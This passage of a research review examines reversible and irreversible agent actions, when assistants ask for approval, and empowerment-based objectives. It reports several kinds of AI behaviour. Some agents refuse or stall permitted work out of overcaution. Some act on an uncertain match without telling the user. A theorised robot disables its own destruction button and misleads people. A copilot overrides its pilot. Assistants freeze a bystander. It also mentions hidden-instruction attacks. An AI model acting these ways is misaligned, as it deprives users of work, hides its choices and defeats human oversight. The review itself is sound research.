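*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme with four classes, but treats a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat it as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. Either can be right, because the class depends on what the message contains as well as on the tool that sends it. A second email solves the problem if the assistant gives a plumber the wrong date, but no correction will help if it tells the buyer the lowest price Ruth would accept.

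Zhai and colleagues mainly study users who change their minds while an agent is working. If the agent has already taken a compensable step that conflicts with the new instructions, it has to compensate for that step, however well it plans. If the step was irreversible, the agent can't carry out the new instructions in full. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they give an agent good reason to leave irreversible steps until last where possible. If the assistant is arranging Ruth's trial stay in the house, it can compare vans and draft her letters before it pays a deposit. This gives her longer to change her mind, at no extra cost.

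### What it costs to go back

An action's class doesn't show how many resources it will take to undo. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore ask whether an agent can undo an action within a given budget. Their weak budget covers the recovery that might work with the fewest resources, while their strong budget covers the worst case.

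Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent. Taking an item out of the basket costs 1 unit. Getting back to the state before an order was placed costs 3 units if the order hasn't shipped: one to cancel, one to search again and one to put the item back in the basket. If the order has shipped, the agent must return it for 10 units instead of cancelling it for 1, so the total is 12. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, forcing another search. The weak budget is therefore 12, while the worst case has no limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may need human approval for any action without an acceptable limit.

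That test can be much too cautious. If each attempt to add the item succeeds half the time, undoing a shipped order has an expected cost of 14 units, only 2 more than the minimum. Canonaco and colleagues' method doesn't use probabilities, so it can't calculate the expected cost that the rule for pausing needs.

Researchers applied the method to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. For 383 of them, it found a firm limit on the number of steps needed to undo the action, usually a single step. For another 506, it found a way to undo the action that would always work eventually but could take any number of steps. It showed that 158 were irreversible and left 813 unclassified. An agent that asked before every action without a firm limit would therefore ask about most of them.

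### How well the labels and the undo steps held up

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Their program applied its own rules correctly in all 738 test cases, but this shows only that the program is consistent, because the expected answers came from the same rules. Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI system's help and rated 148 tools. Of these ratings, 75 matched the original labels, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Some differences came from unclear questions, such as whether to count outsiders who might happen to see a change.

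Toolmakers can also attach hints, for example that a tool only reads data or may destroy it. For 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, the hints implied a different class from the tool's label. One reason is that there is no hint for a compensable step. Nobody has shown that either the hints or the labels are correct, so an assistant shouldn't treat a label as proof that it can undo a step.

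Waghmare and Sufi also tested some undo steps. Restoring a saved copy of a document worked if nobody had edited it since, but otherwise it erased a colleague's later edits. Deleting a new database table also deleted a row that someone had since added. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a richer editor.

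These were small, hand-picked tests, so they don't show how often an undo fails. But they show that a step can become harder to undo as other people build on it. An assistant that relies on being able to undo a step should therefore tell the user about the step quickly.

### Do agents ask, and do they tell?

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents act on a doubtful assumption. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match, and the agent cannot reverse a cancellation. The table gives the share of runs in which agents acted, across 16 tasks of this kind.

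| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Three newest Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models always opened a second record when the search results mentioned one, and never went ahead with the action. This is further evidence against Li's claim that haste is built into such systems. When nothing pointed to a second record, they acted almost every time, as a careful person might have done.

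The danger in that case comes from the search tool. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop, where the search tool returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. These errors stopped completely when the search tool returned no account until the user gave a matching street address. Agents then completed about as many tasks as they had when only one customer had that name and postcode.

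In another test, Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that they could undo the action and gave them a tool for doing so. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often. In one version of the task, four of them became 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act. This is reasonable, because a mistake does less harm if it can be reversed. But 12 agents acted on one record after seeing a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs. For Ruth's folder, acting without mentioning the other match is the £5.01 plan, the worst of the three. The test didn't include the newest models, which may do better.

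Zhao and colleagues propose that, before acting, an agent must verify each assumption or have the user confirm it. Otherwise, it must tell the user about the assumption while the action can still be reversed. This standard applies however unlikely a mistake is, which makes sense when the agent can check for itself with almost no effort but is too strict when it has to interrupt someone. Suppose one search in 1,000 fails to show a second match, the agent then has an even chance of picking the wrong one, and a wrong cancellation costs £300. The expected loss is 15p per search, far less than the £2 it costs to ask the user. Fixing the search would be better than either asking every time or accepting the mistakes.

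### Stopping too often

Some agents hesitate even when nothing is in doubt. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Mistral Large 3 carried out only 8% of requests where exactly one record matched. When the search counted a second record, the earlier agents acted 54% of the time. Adding an instruction to act only within what the user had authorised reduced this to 9%, but for 16 of the 36 agents it also stopped most of the actions that were clearly right.

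Classifying actions hasn't solved this problem. Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to recordings of an older Claude model at work. It would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless tasks. A crude rule based on whether an action changes anything would have required it 1,895 times. The scheme did better against attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads. It would have paused the agent before the harmful step in all 29 attacks they could analyse, compared with 18 for the crude rule, but all of that gain came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

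People may also stop reading requests for approval if they get too many, so unnecessary questions can make the necessary ones less useful. Suppose Ruth has approved so many requests that she would notice only one mistake in ten. Asking about the folder would then prevent an expected loss of £1 instead of £10, and £1 is less than the question costs her.

Refusing to act can do more damage than asking. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave actions a reversibility score from 0 to 1 and blocked those below 0.8. They tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. One small model's airline score rose from 0.29 to 0.47, but a larger model's shop score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Customers often want something irreversible, and the reversibility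 score doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do or whether the customer has agreed to the step. However, the task scores don't directly measure prevented harm, so they may understate the benefit of blocking.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian have the agent pause for more specific reasons, such as missing information, a fact it can't confirm, or a commitment the user hasn't approved. The agent then asks, runs one check, or hands the task to a person. In 144 test scenarios, enforcing these pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and scored 75–92% for usability on tasks the user had authorised.

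Whether that is a good trade depends on how common hazards are. Suppose one action in 100 is hazardous, and we read the usability score as the share of legitimate actions that go ahead without trouble. In every 100 actions, the pauses then stop about 0.9 hazards and cause 8 to 25 needless interruptions. If each interruption costs £2, the pauses are worth having when an average hazard would cost more than about £18 (with 8 interruptions) to £55 (with 25). They would therefore be better suited to an assistant that handles Ruth's bank account than to one that tidies her photographs.

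### What developers tell their models

In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic asks it to give "appropriate weight to the badness of unrecoverable situations". Anthropic also asks Claude to prefer cautious actions when other things are equal, and to accept "a worse expected outcome for a reduction in variance", especially in unfamiliar or unclear situations. It summarizes this as "If in doubt, don't". The same document lists asking more questions than necessary in simple tasks among the faults that make Claude "more annoying and less useful".

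OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Considering this sensitivity is closer to the rule for pausing, since a question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does.

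An agent has reason to be cautious because its estimates may be wrong. This reason is separate from quasi-option value, which does not justify risk aversion, meaning accepting a worse average outcome for less variance. Suppose an action would gain Ruth £60 if it goes well and lose her £5,000 if it doesn't. If the chance of failure is 1%, she gains £9.40 on average. If it is really 2%, she loses £41.20 on average. An agent in an unfamiliar situation can rarely tell 1% from 2%, so it should hold back. Anthropic also warns that Claude may repeat the same error across many conversations, in which case the errors won't cancel out.

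Neither company gives a figure for the cost of an unnecessary question or an irreversible mistake, but Ruth can do so for her own assistant. If a question costs her £2 and the assistant misjudges about one action in 25, it should ask before any step that could cost more than £50 to put right. She could set that limit once and raise it if the assistant makes fewer mistakes than expected.

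## Can an assistant be built to keep its user's options open?

An assistant that follows a rule like Ruth's £50 limit still has to estimate how bad a mistake would be for her, which is hard when nobody knows what she wants. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by giving AI systems the objective of keeping the user able to get whatever she turns out to want, so that the system doesn't have to work out what that is. To train a system this way, they need a score that rises when the user has more options.

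### Counting the futures within reach

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a score and called it empowerment. It measures how much a person's actions can influence the state she ends up in. If A is a sequence of actions and S is the state that follows, her empowerment is

max I(A; S).

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about her actions by seeing only the state they led to. The maximum is over every way she could choose her actions, including ways she wouldn't actually choose them. Engineers use the same formula for channel capacity, the most information a communication line can carry. The unit is the bit, and a free choice between two outcomes counts as one.

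*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) explains that if every action has a predictable result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. Suppose she stands in the middle of a five-by-five grid of squares and can take up to two steps, each to a neighbouring square. She can reach 13 squares, counting her own, so her empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner she can reach only six squares, which gives 2.58 bits. If boxes block both squares next to that corner, she can't move, and her empowerment is zero. An assistant that removes one box lets her reach four squares, which raises her empowerment to 2 bits, and it doesn't need to know where she wants to go.

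Empowerment is lower when a user's actions have unreliable results. If she chooses between two doors but goes through the wrong one a tenth of the time, her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If she goes through the wrong one half the time, it is zero.

The score counts distinguishable futures regardless of their value. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes that many of the action sequences that contribute to the score may lead to bad outcomes. For example, being able to burn down her mother's house would add as much to Ruth's score as being able to sell it.

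### The lander that hovered

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) were the first to test the idea with real users, in *AvE*. They added a bonus for the human's empowerment to an assistant's usual reward. In one simulation, four boxes trapped a person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that chose between two guesses about her destination always got her there if one guess was right, but only 55% of the time if neither was. An assistant trained on empowerment succeeded every time without guessing where she was going, although she took about five steps instead of two or three.

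They then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they approximated it by the spread of the positions the craft might reach. People landed 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with one trained without the bonus. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because the craft could reach more positions from the air than from the ground. An assistant that put too much weight on keeping Ruth's options open could similarly stop her from ever selling.

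In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues proposed "effective empowerment", which measures how much influence a person's likely actions have, rather than the most influence she could have. This measure is much easier to estimate in large settings.

Other researchers wanted to stop AI agents from doing damage as a side effect of their work. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, penalizes an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The future-task penalty, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues published the same year, gives an agent a reason to leave the world in a state where it could still carry out tasks that someone might set later. This could also lead the agent to interfere with people who were about to make those tasks impossible, so the method counts only tasks that would have stayed possible if the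 agent had followed some default, such as doing nothing.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could still do, when it should measure what people could still do. The choice of default also matters. An assistant that compared its actions with doing nothing would assign no penalty to the loss of Ruth's buyer on Friday.

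### Stopping where the decision starts

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied effective empowerment to language models that help people write code. Such an assistant often suggests a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

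They take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and use a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a short piece of text) after the cut, given the text before it. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of 91%, and all four have a probability of 46%. If the threshold for the combined probability is 80%, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The training needs only existing text, not ratings from users.

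The programmer's empowerment, measured as the influence of her next token on the finished program, can't be greater than the uncertainty about that token. If anyone could have predicted the token, typing it gives her almost no control, so she loses little when the assistant types it for her. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee influence, since the name she gives a variable may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

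Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model simulating a programmer who could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a little code. The table shows the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other assistants, which were untrained or trained to write suggestions of a fixed or random length.

| Model playing the programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
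|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six cases, although its 2-point lead in the fifth could easily be chance. The abstract reports an average gain of 192% over one type of baseline, but that is as large as the widest gap in the detailed results, so it seems unlikely to be an average.

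Eighteen people also tried Empower and an untrained assistant without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they preferred Empower. The group accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. But Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so each person accepted roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from the other. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, and people may have liked being interrupted less. The study doesn't report whether they solved more problems with Empower.

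Empower suits a user who knows what she wants but whose assistant can't tell what that is. It leaves the decision to her, but does nothing to keep the decision available until she is ready to make it. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that automatically take actions the user would predictably take herself. That would be risky if the action were permanent, because a predictable step can still be an important one. Ruth's folder of scans was 98% likely to be a duplicate, which would pass a threshold of 80%, yet her assistant had good reason to ask before deleting it.

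### Counting goals instead of futures

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from what a person could achieve if she tried. For each goal g that she might have, let C(g) be the probability that she would reach it if she pursued it, with a discount for goals that take longer. Her power is

log₂ Σ C(g)ᶻ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Heitzig and Potham usually set z to 2, which rewards reliability. Someone who can be sure of either of two goals has 1 bit of power. Someone with an even chance of reaching whichever of four goals she picks has none, since 4 × ¼ = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

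The probabilities in the 2026 version allow for human error. A person with many options is more likely to pick the wrong one, so adding options eventually lowers her power. Under one plausible assumption about how accurately she chooses, about six options is best. She then gets what she wants 60% of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With 20 options, those figures fall to 28% and 0.65 bits.

An assistant can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each further step reduces the value of success by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 89%. Asking her to confirm once raises that chance to 96.4%, but asking twice lowers it to 95.8%. This supports asking once, but the result is the same whether she is buying a sandwich or a house, because the formula doesn't include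 how much a mistake would matter.

The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, but the 2025 paper includes a small experiment. A locked door separated a simulated person from most of a grid. A robot treated every open square as a place she might want to go and learned by trial and error to increase her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of her way.

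Suppose Ruth's two possible goals are to live in the house and to have the money from a good sale. If she sells now, she has the money but can't have the house, so her power is zero. If she keeps the house for a year and can then be sure of either, her power is 1 bit. The table lists these scores with the expected values, in points, from earlier examples, and leaves out discounting.

| Situation | Value of selling now | Value of waiting | Power if she sells | Power if she waits |
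|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that she will want the house | 60 | 77.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% chance that she will want it | 60 | 57.25 | 0 | 1 |
| A developer offers 80 this week | 80 | 77.5 | 0 | 1 |
| She will learn nothing by waiting | 60 | 55 | 0 | 1 |
| The buyer is 90% likely to leave | 60 | 57.25 | 0 | 0.01 |

Ruth has more power if she waits in all five cases, but waiting is the better choice only in the first.

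The formula can be brought closer to quasi-option value. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an average that weights each goal by its current probability. If the average also included what each goal is worth to Ruth, waiting would score 77.5, which is the E[max] term in the economists' formula. That score is right only if she will find out which goal is hers and can still act on it. The power formula assumes the first condition, because it measures how well she would do if she were already pursuing each goal. The corrected score is also only the value of waiting, so an assistant would still have to compare it with the 60 points she could have today.

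Heitzig and Potham leave out what each goal is worth because they doubt that a machine can reliably identify people's real goals, which change, and they fear what a powerful system might do with a mistaken estimate. An assistant that only counts goals avoids misjudging which one Ruth cares about most, but it can't tell when keeping the house is no longer worth the money.

They also expect some behaviour that users may not want. Because people can achieve more with the robot's help, it would usually let them pause it but disable a button that would destroy it. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate.

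### Nine lamps or a house

Suppose an assistant could either keep the house for Ruth or sell it and fit her flat with nine coloured lamps. The lamps can make 512 patterns, which is 9 bits of empowerment. Keeping the house lets her choose between living in it and selling it, which is only 1 bit. An assistant that maximised empowerment, measured as channel capacity, would sell the house and buy the lamps.

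Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that a score based on the number of possible histories can rank useless options above useful ones by any margin. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One robot gives her a board of seven switches, which can't help her reach any of her goals. At each move she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Another robot lets her reach whichever goal she likes. She can do this once, at any of the three moves, or not at all, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. The board scores more than twice as high.

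A defender of empowerment could solve this problem by describing the world in less detail. If the description recorded only where Ruth lives and what she owns, the lamps would add nothing to her empowerment. But whoever writes the description has to know what people care about, and empowerment was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Money and health often count for more when options are measured over a longer period, since a house or a healthy bank balance opens up more later choices than a lamp does. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, though, a longer period makes the problem worse. With 30 moves, the board scores 90 bits and the useful robot scores 6.9.

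Heitzig and Potham's own remedy is to count attainable goals. The switches then score nothing unless a pattern of switches is on the list of goals. If someone lists all 512 lamp patterns, the formula gives 9 bits too, because it treats every goal alike. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw up the list from what language models have learned about human goals. That should keep most lamp patterns out, but it won't show how much more a home matters than a good parking space.

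Problems like this may be rarer in practice than the examples suggest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, and ranked the situations by channel capacity and by attainable goals. The two rankings agreed on the order of about four in five pairs. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so no useless options could inflate the capacity score.

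Du and colleagues' approach offers a more modest defence. If the assistant already has a rough idea of what Ruth wants, a small bonus for empowerment can decide between plans that look about equally good. The lamps would then do little harm, but somebody has to choose the size of the bonus. If the assistant has already worked out the value of waiting, the bonus also counts the open option's value twice.

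### Options taken from someone else

Keeping one person's options open can close off another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this by simulating a user, an assistant that moves boxes for her, and a bystander with his own places to go, all on a five-by-five grid. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment when the assistant was trained with his effective empowerment when it moved at random. They counted the trained assistant as disempowering him if his empowerment was lower with it.

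They tested each of four kinds of assistant in 100 random layouts. They trained each kind either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
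| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither kind of assistant was trained to harm the bystander, but one blocked the square he was trying to reach, and another left him trapped in a corner because freeing him did not help the user. The assistants that inferred the user's goal froze him whenever he came near her, perhaps because his movements got in the way. Yang and colleagues think the assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze him because they already treated his movements as random.

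These figures compare the assistant with a robot that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free a trapped man by accident. A robot that ignores him therefore counts as disempowering him even if it never touches his boxes. He may also lose empowerment without being worse off, if he loses only routes he would never have taken.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to raise the sum of the two characters' empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the user's assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased his empowerment in 52% of them and made no clear difference in the rest. The user reached fewer of her goals as a result. Heitzig and Potham would give more weight to whoever has less power. In their 2025 version, taking away a person's last choice between two goals outweighs any gain to someone who already has such a choice.

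Ruth's buyer is a bystander in this sense. If he promises to sell the house back to her in a year, he can't safely knock down a wall or settle his children in the local school. Economists deal with this through the fee, since he can refuse the deal if the fee is too low. The bystander on the grid could not refuse, and neither can a tenant who has to move out so that Ruth can try living in the house.

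### More options when in doubt

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an assistant should do what seems best for its user when it has a good idea of her preferences, and give more weight to her empowerment as its confidence falls. This is one of five principles for systems that may change what people want as well as serve it. Others would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, and forbid it to make her factual beliefs less accurate.

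They also extend the idea of an option to include a person's freedom to change her mind, which they think an assistant should protect along with the alternatives themselves. Ruth's house might still be available next year, but if her assistant has spent the year persuading her that she is a city person, she has lost some of her ability to choose it. None of the other scores measures this loss unless someone adds her beliefs and preferences to the description of the world.

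Kanwal and Tran give no formula for the weight. Their principle fits the economists' argument in one respect, since quasi-option value shrinks as Ruth becomes surer of what she wants. But even when someone is unsure, an open option is worth little if they are unlikely to learn anything in time.

The assistant therefore needs to estimate how likely its doubts are to clear up, as well as how large they are. It could ask Ruth every month or so what she has found out. If she is as torn after six months in the house as she was on the first day, and can't name anything she is still waiting to learn, the assistant's confidence in her preferences will still be low. Under Kanwal and Tran's principle it would keep protecting her options, when it should probably be helping her choose.
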